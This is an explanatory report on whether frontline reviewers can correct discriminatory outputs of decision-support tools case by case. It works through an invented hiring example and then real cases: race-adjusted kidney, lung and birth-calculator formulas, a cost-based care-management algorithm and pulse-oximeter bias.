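# Relying on frontline staff to correct discriminatory AI outputs one case at a time

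## What case-by-case correction means and what it requires

Case-by-case correction means relying on the person who receives an AI output about an individual to notice when it is discriminatory and decide differently. Hospitals, courts, welfare agencies and employers all depend on it to some degree. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give an example from hiring in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Applicants record video answers to interview questions, software transcribes them, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants uses the transcripts to score each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent. A hiring manager decides whom to invite to an in-person interview and can ignore the score. Suppose the employer also adds a recommendation to invite applicants who score 60 or above, and gives the manager five minutes per applicant. For one applicant, the manager sees a score of 54, a recommendation against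 inviting, and a file with the recording, transcript and CV. The manager accepts or overrides the recommendation, then opens the next file.

The manager is a *reviewer*, the frontline person who receives an AI output about one case and makes or approves the decision. Clinicians, caseworkers and judges have the same role with other tools. The scoring system is a *decision-support tool*, which can be anything from a printed formula to a large AI model, as long as a person makes the decision that the output informs. An *override* is a reviewer's decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), uses slightly wider wording, requiring that a person be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output of a high-risk system. For example, a manager who disregards the score of 54, reads the file from scratch and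 still declines to invite the applicant has exercised judgment but has not overridden the tool.

Policy documents usually call all this human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) limits that term to judgment exercised when an algorithm gives a specific prediction, and excludes institutional controls such as public task forces.

A *protected group* consists of people who share a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. A *disparity* is any difference between groups in decisions or error rates, whether or not there is a good reason for it. *Systematic bias* is a narrower term for an error that repeatedly disadvantages one group when no difference in need, risk or merit justifies it. The hiring tool's transcription is a likely example. Gaube and colleagues list as known weaknesses that poor audio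 makes the transcription less accurate, especially when the applicant's first language is not English, and that the resulting mistakes can lower the score.

### Measuring a difference between groups

This example uses 300 invented applicants. Group B is an ethnic minority, many of whose members learned English as a second language, and group A is everyone else. We also assume we know which applicants would do the job well, though no employer really knows this.

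| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suited, and the tool recommends them | 80 | 25 |
| Suited, but the tool does not recommend them | 20 | 25 |
| Unsuited, but the tool recommends them | 20 | 10 |
| Unsuited, and the tool does not recommend them | 80 | 40 |
| All applicants | 200 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that actually has the condition or outcome the tool predicts, which here is suitability for the job. It is 50% in both groups, with 100 of 200 people suitable in group A and 50 of 100 in group B.

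The tool recommends 80 + 20 = 100 of the 200 applicants in group A, a selection rate of 50 percent. In group B it recommends 25 + 10 = 35 of 100, or 35 percent. The *selection rate ratio* is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the other's. Here it is 35 / 50 = 0.70, and equal rates would give 1. In *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does the same division, which it calls "relative likelihood", to check a model that flags requests for advance benefit payments as possible fraud. The department calls a disparity notable when the ratio falls outside the range 0.80 to 1.25, as the invented hiring tool's ratio does.

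The *false negative rate* is the share of suited applicants whom the tool rejects. It is 20 percent in group A (20 of 100) and 50 percent in group B (25 of 50). The *false positive rate* is the share of unsuited applicants whom the tool wrongly flags as suited. It is 20 percent in both groups (20 of 100 in group A and 10 of 50 in group B). The gap between the groups therefore comes from the tool rejecting suited applicants from group B two and a half times as often as those from group A.

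Being flagged by a hiring tool helps an applicant, so the harm comes from false negatives, which exclude qualified people. With a fraud model, the harm falls on innocent claimants who are flagged.

A low selection rate ratio does not establish bias by itself, because base rates can differ. If instead only 20 of the 100 applicants in group B are suited, and the tool makes errors at the same rates as in group A, 20 percent of each kind, it recommends 16 suited and 16 unsuited applicants from group B, 32 in all. The ratio is 32 / 50 = 0.64, lower than before, although the tool is now equally accurate for both groups. DWP makes a similar argument when it writes that fraud risk is unevenly spread across types of claim and that some disparity may follow from this. The reasoning is sound, but it depends heavily on knowing the true base rate. DWP counts a referral as correct when one of its own employees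 refused the payment, but a refusal does not prove fraud.

### Errors in one file and errors across many

Some errors can affect anyone, regardless of group, and these often leave a trace in the file. For example, noise from a passing lorry can garble one answer in a recording's transcript and lower the score. A manager who glances at the transcript will probably see that something went wrong, play the recording and override the score.

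Now suppose the transcription software handles a certain accent slightly worse, occasionally dropping a qualifier or a technical word. The transcript still reads as passable English. An applicant who deserved a 61 gets a 54, which is an ordinary score that many applicants deserve. People with this accent score several points too low on average, but a manager can't see that from any single file. The manager might in principle estimate the average from memory, but may see too few applicants from the group to do so.

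*What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, an essay in the online magazine Psyche, distinguishes between a person's complaint that an algorithm classified them wrongly and the complaint that the algorithm fails systematically, which involves claiming a right to a well-calibrated instrument. The essay favours recognising the second claim, partly because letting people appeal individual results can increase the number of errors as well as reduce it. Gaube and colleagues divide the work of oversight similarly. In their account, a hiring manager checks whether the score is usable for a particular applicant, a technician monitors how scores shift between subgroups over time, and compliance officers judge whether a reported problem is one of fairness.

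A systematic fault can still show in a single case if someone knows where to look. Some clinical formulas contain a race coefficient, a number that changes the result according to the patient's recorded race, and anyone who reads the formula can see it. The manager in Gaube and colleagues' example has a warning tool that tracks audio quality and transcription errors, which would flag some of the affected applicants. How much of a systematic bias reviewers can detect this way depends on the tool and on what the institution shows them.

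### Why institutions rely on reviewers

The EU Policy Lab, in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), acknowledges that one might intuitively expect human oversight to act as a check on AI bias. Institutions rely heavily on this oversight. DWP describes the human decision that follows every fraud referral as the "ultimate safeguard" around its model. It also withholds the risk rating from the employee who decides and does not reveal that a model made the referral, so the employee can neither rely on the score nor question it. Britain's Home Office gave a comparable account of IPIC, a tool that recommends which immigration cases to act on next. In a statement reproduced by the ICO, the UK's information regulator, the Home Office said that a member of staff accepts or rejects each recommendation and that there are no targets for either.

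The best argument for reviewers is that they may have information the tool lacks. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of a system that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The assumption is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a physician who knows the patient can adjust for that. Green argues more broadly that in public services, judges, social workers and police officers apply general policies to particular people in situations the rule writers did not foresee, while an algorithm follows the decision rules it already has. Many people also hold that government decisions should respond to individual circumstances.

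Reviewers can also answer for their decisions. Crootof and colleagues list this as a reason to keep a person in the process, along with a reviewer's ability to explain a decision in terms the affected person can understand and contest. But Green argues that oversight rules let agencies and vendors shift blame for a bad algorithm onto the frontline worker who approved its output.

Human review can also give people a chance to be heard. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, mentions the belief that a person is easier to talk to than a machine and might change their mind. An applicant could explain, for example, that the microphone was failing. But this is possible only if the reviewer meets or hears from the applicant, and the hiring manager with five minutes and a recording does neither.

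These are all good reasons to involve a person, and they would still be good reasons if the tool had no bias. They mostly concern treating one individual properly. Crootof and colleagues distinguish correcting bias from catching factual errors and adapting to special circumstances, because an output can be statistically accurate on the data behind it and still reflect a systemic bias that conflicts with social values. A reviewer can be excellent at the other two tasks and still make little progress on correcting bias.

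### What a correction has to achieve

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four requirements for the person in charge. They need the power to change the result, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. Someone who meets all four is well placed to put a single case right. Removing a bias from a group's results takes a chain of events that runs across many cases:

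1. The bias is visible in the individual case.
2. The reviewer departs from the output.
3. The departures fall on the people whom the bias harmed.
4. There are enough of them to change the group's results.

The table gives these conditions a size. The tool turned away 25 suited applicants from group B. To bring that group's false negative rate down to the 20 percent of group A, managers would have to rescue 15 of the 25. (The selection rate would then be 50 percent in both groups.)

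**Visibility.** The manager needs some way to see that this particular 54 is wrong. *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (2022) describes two kinds of information that could help: a sign that the tool is unreliable in the case at hand, such as an alert about a garbled transcript, or independent evidence that the output is mistaken, such as an outstanding work sample. Without either, the manager has only a general suspicion. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that judging whether a decision is biased requires knowing the true, unbiased outcome, and an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, point out that the reviewer also needs a standard of fairness. The invented tool, for example, is fair when judged by its false positive rates but badly unfair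 when judged by its false negative rates.

Case-by-case correction works only if a manager who doubts the score acts on that doubt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) asks that reviewers know they may override the tool, that their training include cases where it is known to be wrong, and that overriding not damage their careers when management measures how many cases they process. These conditions are hard for an ordinary office to meet. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes how Polish employment services used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. Even without such pressure,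 reviewers are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation with too little scrutiny.

Case-by-case correction requires managers to identify the applicants the tool has wronged. Suppose they know only that it reportedly treats group B badly, so they invite some of the group's 65 rejected applicants at random. Only 25 of the 65 are suited. To reach 15 of those, the managers would have to invite about 39 people, 24 of them unsuited. This would raise group B's false positive rate from 20 percent to 68 percent.

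Accurate overrides can also leave a disparity in place. Suppose managers correct 40 percent of wrongful rejections in each group. The false negative rate falls from 20 to 12 percent in group A and from 50 to 30 percent in group B. More suited applicants get an interview, but a suited applicant from group B is still two and a half times as likely to be rejected as one from group A. To close the gap, the overrides have to favour the group that the tool disadvantages.

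The share of applicants rescued shrinks at each step. If the fault is visible in 40 percent of the affected files, and managers override the tool in half of the cases where they see it, they rescue 20 percent (0.4 × 0.5) of the 25 wrongly rejected applicants. That is 5 people, which lowers group B's false negative rate from 50 to 40 percent. Rescuing 15 would require, for example, that the fault be visible in 80 percent of the files and that managers override the tool in 75 percent of those. If managers are busy and read only the applications that the tool recommends, they rescue nobody, because they never open the affected files.

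Some harm also happens before anyone reviews the case. EDPS gives the example of a system that picks out people for arrest and search. An officer who reviews the case afterwards can let the person go, which would count as an override, but the search has already happened.

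## Clinical formulas that adjust for race

A race coefficient should be the easiest systematic bias for a reviewer to catch, because the clinician knows which patients it applies to and can easily recalculate the result without it. American doctors used such adjustments for years when they estimated kidney function, read breathing tests and advised women on how to give birth. These formulas are far simpler than a hiring model, so they are a favourable test of case-by-case correction.

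### The kidney estimate

Kidneys filter waste out of the blood, and the glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is how much they filter per minute. Doctors can measure it by giving the patient a marker substance and tracking how quickly the kidneys clear it, but they rarely do this in routine care. Instead they estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. This estimate (eGFR) is given in millilitres per minute for a standard body size, and a lower number means worse kidney function. Laboratories automatically include it in the report when a doctor orders a creatinine test, according to *Diagnostic challenges of diabetic kidney disease*.

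In 2009 a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published an equation that came into wide use:

eGFR = 141 × min(SCr/κ, 1)^α × max(SCr/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

SCr is the patient's creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. For men κ is 0.9 and α is −0.411, and for women they are 0.7 and −0.329. When creatinine is above κ, as it is in anyone with failing kidneys, the "min" term equals 1 and has no effect. The last factor is the race coefficient, which raises the estimate by 15.9 percent for every patient recorded as Black.

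For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6, which is four times κ, the equation gives 141 × 4^−1.209 × 0.993^50, or 141 × 0.1871 × 0.7038, which is about 18.6. If he is recorded as Black, the coefficient raises the result to 21.5.

In the United States, a patient who has not started dialysis begins to gain waiting time for a kidney transplant once the eGFR is 20 or lower. Waiting time earns priority points, which move patients up the list, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. The man qualifies now if his record lists him as white, but if it lists him as Black, he has to wait until his creatinine reaches about 3.83, when a white man with the same blood test would have an eGFR of 17.3. If his eGFR without the race coefficient falls by 2 points a year, the coefficient delays the start of his waiting time by about 16 months.

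### What the clinician could see and change

Doctors often had both a race-adjusted and an unadjusted estimate of a patient's kidney function. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, says in HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) that laboratory reports before 2021 typically gave one value for Black patients and another for everyone else. Some charts probably held only the adjusted value. When transplant programs later had to document old results, the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance (2023) told them they could submit either a report with both values or a race-adjusted estimate with a new calculation that left out race.

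A doctor who had both values could override the coefficient by using the unadjusted one, 18.6, but this was hard to justify. Boston Medical Center notes that national guidelines recommended the race-based equations, so the doctor would have been setting the guidelines aside. The reason for doing so applied equally to every Black patient, and nothing about this particular man showed that the adjustment was wrong for him.

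The doctor could have looked for evidence of the error by testing for cystatin C, a blood protein that gives a second estimate of kidney function that doesn't depend on race. But clinics do not routinely test for it, according to NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults*, a reference page from the US government's kidney research institute. If a doctor had measured the man's GFR and found 18.6 where the report said 21.5, the 16 percent error would have looked like the 2009 equation's ordinary imprecision. When its developers compared its estimates with measured GFR, one in five among patients scoring below 60 was off by more than 30 percent.

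The coefficient also harmed some patients before any transplant specialist saw them. Boston Medical Center describes delays in referral to kidney specialists and in joining the waiting list, and a specialist cannot override the score of a patient whose family doctor never referred him. Patients were unlikely to object, since few knew the formula adjusted for race. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) describes Craig Merritt, who after three years on dialysis began to wonder whether he would ever get a kidney. He did not know that the calculation made it harder for Black patients to get on the list.

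It is unclear how many doctors used the lower value anyway, but the later correction shows roughly how many patients had received no correction from their doctors.

### The new equation and the recalculated waiting list

In 2021 CKD-EPI published an equation without race:

eGFR = 142 × min(SCr/κ, 1)^α × max(SCr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

Here κ is unchanged, and α is −0.302 for men and −0.241 for women. The 50-year-old man now scores 19.7 (142 × 0.1895 × 0.7327), whatever his race. The last column of the table gives the creatinine level at which a man his age reaches the transplant threshold.

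| Equation | eGFR at creatinine 3.6 | Creatinine at which eGFR reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, recorded as non-Black | 18.6 | 3.39 |
| 2009, recorded as Black | 21.5 | 3.83 |
| 2021, any race | 19.7 | 3.56 |

The new threshold falls between the two old ones, so Black men of this age qualify earlier and other men of this age qualify a little later. A white man of this age with a creatinine of 3.45 would have gained waiting time under the 2009 equation but not under the 2021 one.

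The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US waiting list, barred race-based formulas starting 27 July 2022. That helped future patients, but Black candidates already on the list had lost waiting time that a new formula would not restore. On 5 December 2022, the network's board approved a second policy, which took effect on 5 January 2023, according to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*. Every kidney program had a year to find the Black candidates on its list whom the coefficient had affected and apply for the waiting time they should have had. In its *Implementation notice*, the nonprofit United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) told programs about a reporting tool that would list the candidates registered as Black.

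According to OPTN, a candidate qualified if the old calculation had given more than 20 and a race-neutral one would have given 20 or less. The man in the example qualifies, with results of 21.5 and 19.7. Because the network had identified the group and set the rule, no doctor had to suspect an error in an individual result.

Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 candidates received a correction, according to a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues in JAMA Internal Medicine (reported by HealthDay, 2026). The corrections credited candidates with a total of 51,061 years of waiting time. The median gain was 1.7 years, and the middle half of gains ranged from 0.9 to 3.0 years (HCPLive). The average wait for a kidney is three to five years (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so the typical correction was at least a third of the average wait. The study covered 56,344 Black candidates, so more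 than a third of them had lost time that no clinician's override had restored.

Khazanchi and colleagues also compared transplant rates before and after the policy. Among Black candidates, the rate rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then declined slowly. Among other candidates, the rate didn't change significantly when the policy began, then showed the same slow decline. A comparison over time can't rule out other causes, but a general increase in transplants would probably have shown up in both groups.

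The policy could help only people on the list, not patients who had died or whose doctors never referred them. According to Boston Medical Center, transplant centres also varied in how consistently they applied for corrections. The network has since tightened the continuing duty to look for affected candidates, effective 10 September 2025 (OPTN, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, 2025).

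### Whether race belongs in the kidney equation

The 2009 developers had measured GFR for 8,254 people in ten studies, about a third of them Black. At the same creatinine, age and sex, the Black participants' kidneys filtered about 16 percent more on average, and *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) traces the race coefficient of 1.159 to that comparison. Researchers suggested that the difference arose because Black people had more muscle, which produces creatinine, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. David Jones, a historian of medicine at Harvard, told The Markup that many of these tools began as an effort to do right by Black patients, but that their makers did not look carefully enough at how they worked in practice.

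If the data are right, removing the coefficient can harm patients, because an estimate that is too low can lead to a false diagnosis or too small a dose of a drug. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimates that deleting the coefficient from the 2009 equation and changing nothing else would move about 981,000 more Black adults into the range for chronic kidney disease, raising the share from 5.8 to 10.4 percent. Some of them would have disease that the coefficient had masked. Others would probably not have the disease, since *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* cites evidence that deletion alone makes the estimates for Black adults systematically too low.

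This is why the 2021 developers refitted the whole equation, which reduced the error but did not eliminate it. NIDDK says the new equation runs about 4 percent too high for non-Black patients and about 4 percent too low for Black patients. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, says the European federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 equation, but without a separate value for Black patients, because Black people make up a smaller share of the population in Europe. It also says the 2009 equation is more accurate than the 2021 one for non-Black people.

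One can accept the average difference and still object to the coefficient. Race is a social category, and a yes-or-no entry in a record is a poor guide to one patient's muscle mass. If muscle is the reason for the difference, a frail Black patient on dialysis gets an upward adjustment meant for people with more muscle. The equation has no term for muscle. Race helps to predict kidney function mainly because creatinine is an imperfect measure, and a second measurement can provide much of the same information. NIDDK prefers an equation that combines creatinine with cystatin C, especially near a critical value such as the transplant threshold.

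But the more accurate equation may do less for equal access. UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds* quotes Elaine Ku, who found that the combined equation still left racial differences in the waiting time that patients build up before dialysis. The race-free creatinine equation appeared to reduce those differences most, perhaps partly because it slightly underestimates Black patients' kidney function, so they reach the threshold of 20 a little sooner. Some research suggests that kidney disease progresses faster in Black patients and that doctors refer them later. Someone who gives weight to those disadvantages could reasonably accept a small error in Black patients' favour.

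Most American laboratories have switched to the race-free equation. *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation* (Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which the share using it rose from 30 percent in 2022 to 66 percent in 2023. Adoption was still uneven in October 2026, according to *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026). Drug dosing is one of the gaps. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called for a nationwide move to race-free estimates in medication decisions.

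### Lung-function reference values

Spirometry measures how much air a person can blow out and how fast. A laboratory compares the result with a reference value for healthy people of the same age, sex and height. In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international research group, published reference equations that also depended on ethnic group. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* explains that the equations included ethnic group because Black people's measured lung function is on average 12 to 15 percent lower than that of white people of the same age, sex and height.

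Suppose a man blows out 3.0 litres, and the reference value for a white man of his age and height is 4.0 litres. His result is 75 percent of the reference value, below the 80 percent that doctors have traditionally used as the cutoff for normal. If the reference value for a Black man is 13 percent lower, at 3.48 litres, the same breath is 86 percent of the reference value and he appears healthy.

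The adjustment is much harder for a reviewer to see here because it is built into the reference value to which the laboratory compares the patient's breath. Brems and colleagues surveyed 66 doctors in early 2024, nearly all of them lung specialists at academic hospitals. Sixteen percent were not sure whether their own laboratory used a race-specific equation. The survey also asked how the percentages would compare for a Black and a white patient who were otherwise identical, first under race-specific equations and then under race-neutral ones. Only half the doctors got both answers right. Only 29 percent of those invited took part, and they may well have known more about the subject than most. A doctor who doesn't know that an adjustment exists, or whether it raises or lowers the result, has little chance of overriding it.

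In 2022 GLI published a single set of equations, GLI Global, which averages across the groups, and in April 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended switching to it. *From Recommendation to Reality* (Vyas and Levy, 2026) explains why this change has gone more slowly than the change to the kidney equation. Researchers can check an eGFR against a measured GFR, but no such standard exists for lungs. A lower reference value for Black patients is right if healthy lungs differ in size between the groups, but wrong if the gap comes from polluted air or childhood illness, because the equation then treats harm as normal.

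*Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites studies in which race-adjusted equations predicted clinical events no better than race-neutral ones. Vyas and Levy add that Black patients whom race-neutral equations newly classify as having abnormal lungs later lose lung function faster, as one would expect if many of them are really ill. But a quarter of the doctors Brems and colleagues surveyed named misclassified disease as the main drawback of race-neutral equations, and one worried that healthy patients would get abnormal results because differences in lung function between racial groups do not seem to come entirely from social conditions.

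Diao and colleagues estimated in 2024 that switching to race-free lung function equations could reclassify the breathing of 12.5 million Americans. Findings of non-obstructive impairment, which often lead to tests for stiff or small lungs, would rise by 141 percent among Black people and fall by 69 percent among white people. Yearly disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans. The old and new equations were about equally good at predicting symptoms and death, so the choice between them mostly affects who is classified as ill. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the estimates.

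The change could also harm Black patients. A worse score can bring earlier treatment, a disability payment or a higher place on the lung transplant list, but it can also disqualify someone from working as a firefighter. Vyas and Levy describe a study by Bonner and colleagues suggesting that surgeons might hesitate to remove a lung tumour from a Black patient whose score had dropped, even though the patient's lungs had not changed. Vyas and Levy think the answer is to teach surgeons what the new scores mean, and they regard the shift in disability payments as an overdue recalibration.

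In 2026 the field is split on race-free lung equations. About half of the doctors in the survey worked with laboratories that had switched to them, but Vyas and Levy suspect the national share is lower because academic hospitals tend to move first. Veterans Affairs, which had quickly adopted the race-free kidney equation, has suspended the lung change after about 30 percent of its laboratories had switched.

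### The calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean

A woman who has had one caesarean can often choose between having another and attempting a vaginal birth. An online calculator estimates the attempt's chance of success. According to the New York hospital system NYU Langone, the original version put that chance 20 percent lower for Black and Hispanic women than for white women. If a white woman's estimate was 70 percent, an otherwise identical Black woman's would be about 56 percent.

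The obstetrician entered the patient's race, so the adjustment was visible, and a sceptical doctor could have changed the entry and run the calculation again. A lower score could still lead the doctor to recommend a caesarean or the woman to choose one, and NYU Langone describes the surgery as more likely to cause complications such as haemorrhage. An error here is also hard to discover afterwards, because a woman who has the caesarean never finds out whether a vaginal birth would have succeeded.

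The birth calculator's researchers removed race from it in 2021. Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Researchers remove race from childbirth calculator in effort to advance equity* (2021) pointed out that obstetricians use the tool online, so a corrected version could reach the whole country quickly. Lung laboratories, by contrast, have to change their systems one by one. Vyas and Levy treat the birth calculator as one of the easy cases.

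### Other tools that use race

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes how more and more hospitals and medical societies are dropping tools that adjust for race. Vyas and Levy count at least eight algorithms that their makers have revised since 2020. But The Markup cites a March 2025 count of 42 risk calculators and guidance on 15 medications that still used race or ethnicity. It also reports that many physicians and hospital systems are fighting to keep such adjustments.

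Removing race as an input will be less effective for newer tools. Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026), in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, argue that this is not enough for an AI model because its historical training data still carry the old bias. For example, a model trained on past lung diagnoses could reproduce the 2012 reference values without receiving a patient's race, and its report would have no second line for the doctor to read.

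## Bias from the wrong prediction target or a faulty measurement

Many biased tools contain no race coefficient for a clinician to find. Some are biased because developers trained a model to predict the wrong outcome, as with a care-management score used in American hospitals. Others are biased because a device measures some patients less accurately than others, as the oxygen sensor on a patient's finger does.

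### A score that predicted cost instead of need

American hospitals and insurers run care-management programs that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. These programs are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

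The software uses a patient's insurance claims data from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. It predicts how much the patient's care will cost in the coming year, and that prediction is the risk score. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program. For each patient above the 55th percentile, it sent the primary care doctor information from the patient's records and asked the doctor to consider enrolling the patient.

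The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their health records from 2013 to 2015. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score.

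The software was good at predicting cost. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, such as difficulty getting transport or time off work, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' own biases. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, conclude that the mathematics worked but the target was wrong. A test of how accurately the software predicted cost for each race would have found little wrong.

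Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how many patients lost out. They compared a white patient just above the 97th percentile with a Black patient just below it. If the Black patient had more chronic conditions, they swapped the two, and they repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, so 288 of every 1,000 places would have gone to a different patient. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which are not available to any model in advance, so a real tool would probably raise the Black share by less.

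### Retraining on other targets

The researchers then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data. The models left out race and differed only in the outcome they predicted. The researchers trained each model on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Outcome the model predicts | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
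|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share, but it also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters if the program exists to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable target for that purpose. But they point out that these programs mostly work by preventing medical crises, so even a hospital whose only goal is to save money might do better to predict avoidable cost.

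The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide and found the same bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced the target with a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent.

### How much doctors' discretion changed

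The hospital's doctors could have corrected some of this. They knew their patients, could see information from their records, and could enrol patients with a very wide range of scores. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2 percent were Black.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared this with four simulated ways of filling the same number of places.

| How the program fills its places | Black share |
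|---|---|
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions overall | 29.2% |

The random draw selects patients at the actual enrolment rate for each score level, regardless of anything else about them, so it shows roughly what would have happened if doctors had followed the score blindly. Compared with that draw, the doctors' choices raised the Black share of enrolled patients by 0.9 percentage points. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level would have raised it by 8.6 points, so the doctors achieved about a tenth of what was possible without changing the score. The paper concludes that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even that may overstate their effect, because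 the paper's statistical test could not distinguish the 0.9-point increase from chance (P = 0.8348).

The doctors could have done better without suspecting racial bias by enrolling the sickest patients at each score level. Judged by active chronic conditions, they did not do this. The patients they enrolled accounted for 3.3 percent of all such conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4 percent for the random draw and 6.4 percent for the selection by predicted illness. The doctors may not have caused all of the shortfall, because enrolment also depended on the patient's clinic, insurance history and other factors that the simulations left out. The evidence on discretion comes from one hospital, since the manufacturer's national analysis covered only the scores.

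A doctor might well have noticed that one patient was sicker than the score implied, and enrolled that patient. But scores are too high for some patients and too low for others in every racial group, and the average racial gap at the 97th percentile was one chronic condition. To see a racial pattern, a doctor would have had to compare many patients of different races who had the same score. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that clinicians may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect past undertreatment.

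Nobody would have noticed the bias from the program's enrolment figures either. Black patients made up 11.9 percent of the sample and 19.2 percent of those enrolled, so they were selected at about 1.8 times the rate of other patients. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with how ill the patients were.

### Oxygen readings that are too high

A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip and shines red and infrared light through it. Blood carrying oxygen absorbs the two kinds of light differently from blood that is not. The device uses this difference to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that carries oxygen. In an experiment on live pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that skin pigment makes the red-light signal less responsive to changes in oxygen. The reading may therefore fall too little when oxygen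 falls.

The accurate test of oxygen saturation is a sample of arterial blood. Researchers look for *occult hypoxaemia*, in which the blood sample shows a saturation below 88 percent but the oximeter shows 92 percent or more. The patient is in danger, but the screen shows an acceptable number and no warning. Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues (2022), in *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, chose 92 percent as the cutoff because clinicians would probably not give more oxygen at or above it.

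Much of the recent concern began with a study by Sjoding and colleagues in the New England Journal of Medicine. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, summarises its results. Valbuena and colleagues studied general wards in US veterans' hospitals, and *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* covers patients in hospital with COVID-19. The table gives the rates of occult hypoxaemia.

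| Study | Oximeter reading | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sjoding and colleagues, intensive care | 92–96% | 11.7% | not given | 3.6% |
| Valbuena and colleagues, general wards | 92–100% | 19.6% | 16.2% | 15.6% |
| *Clinical Outcomes*, COVID-19 | 92–96% | 18.3% | 20.9% | 13.0% |

The rows are not directly comparable. For example, Valbuena and colleagues counted readings, while the COVID-19 study counted patients. Doctors also tend to order arterial tests for patients they are worried about, so the rates are probably higher than they would be among patients in general. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concludes that Black patients probably have occult hypoxaemia more often than white patients. It found too little evidence to say how far this leads to unequal medical outcomes.

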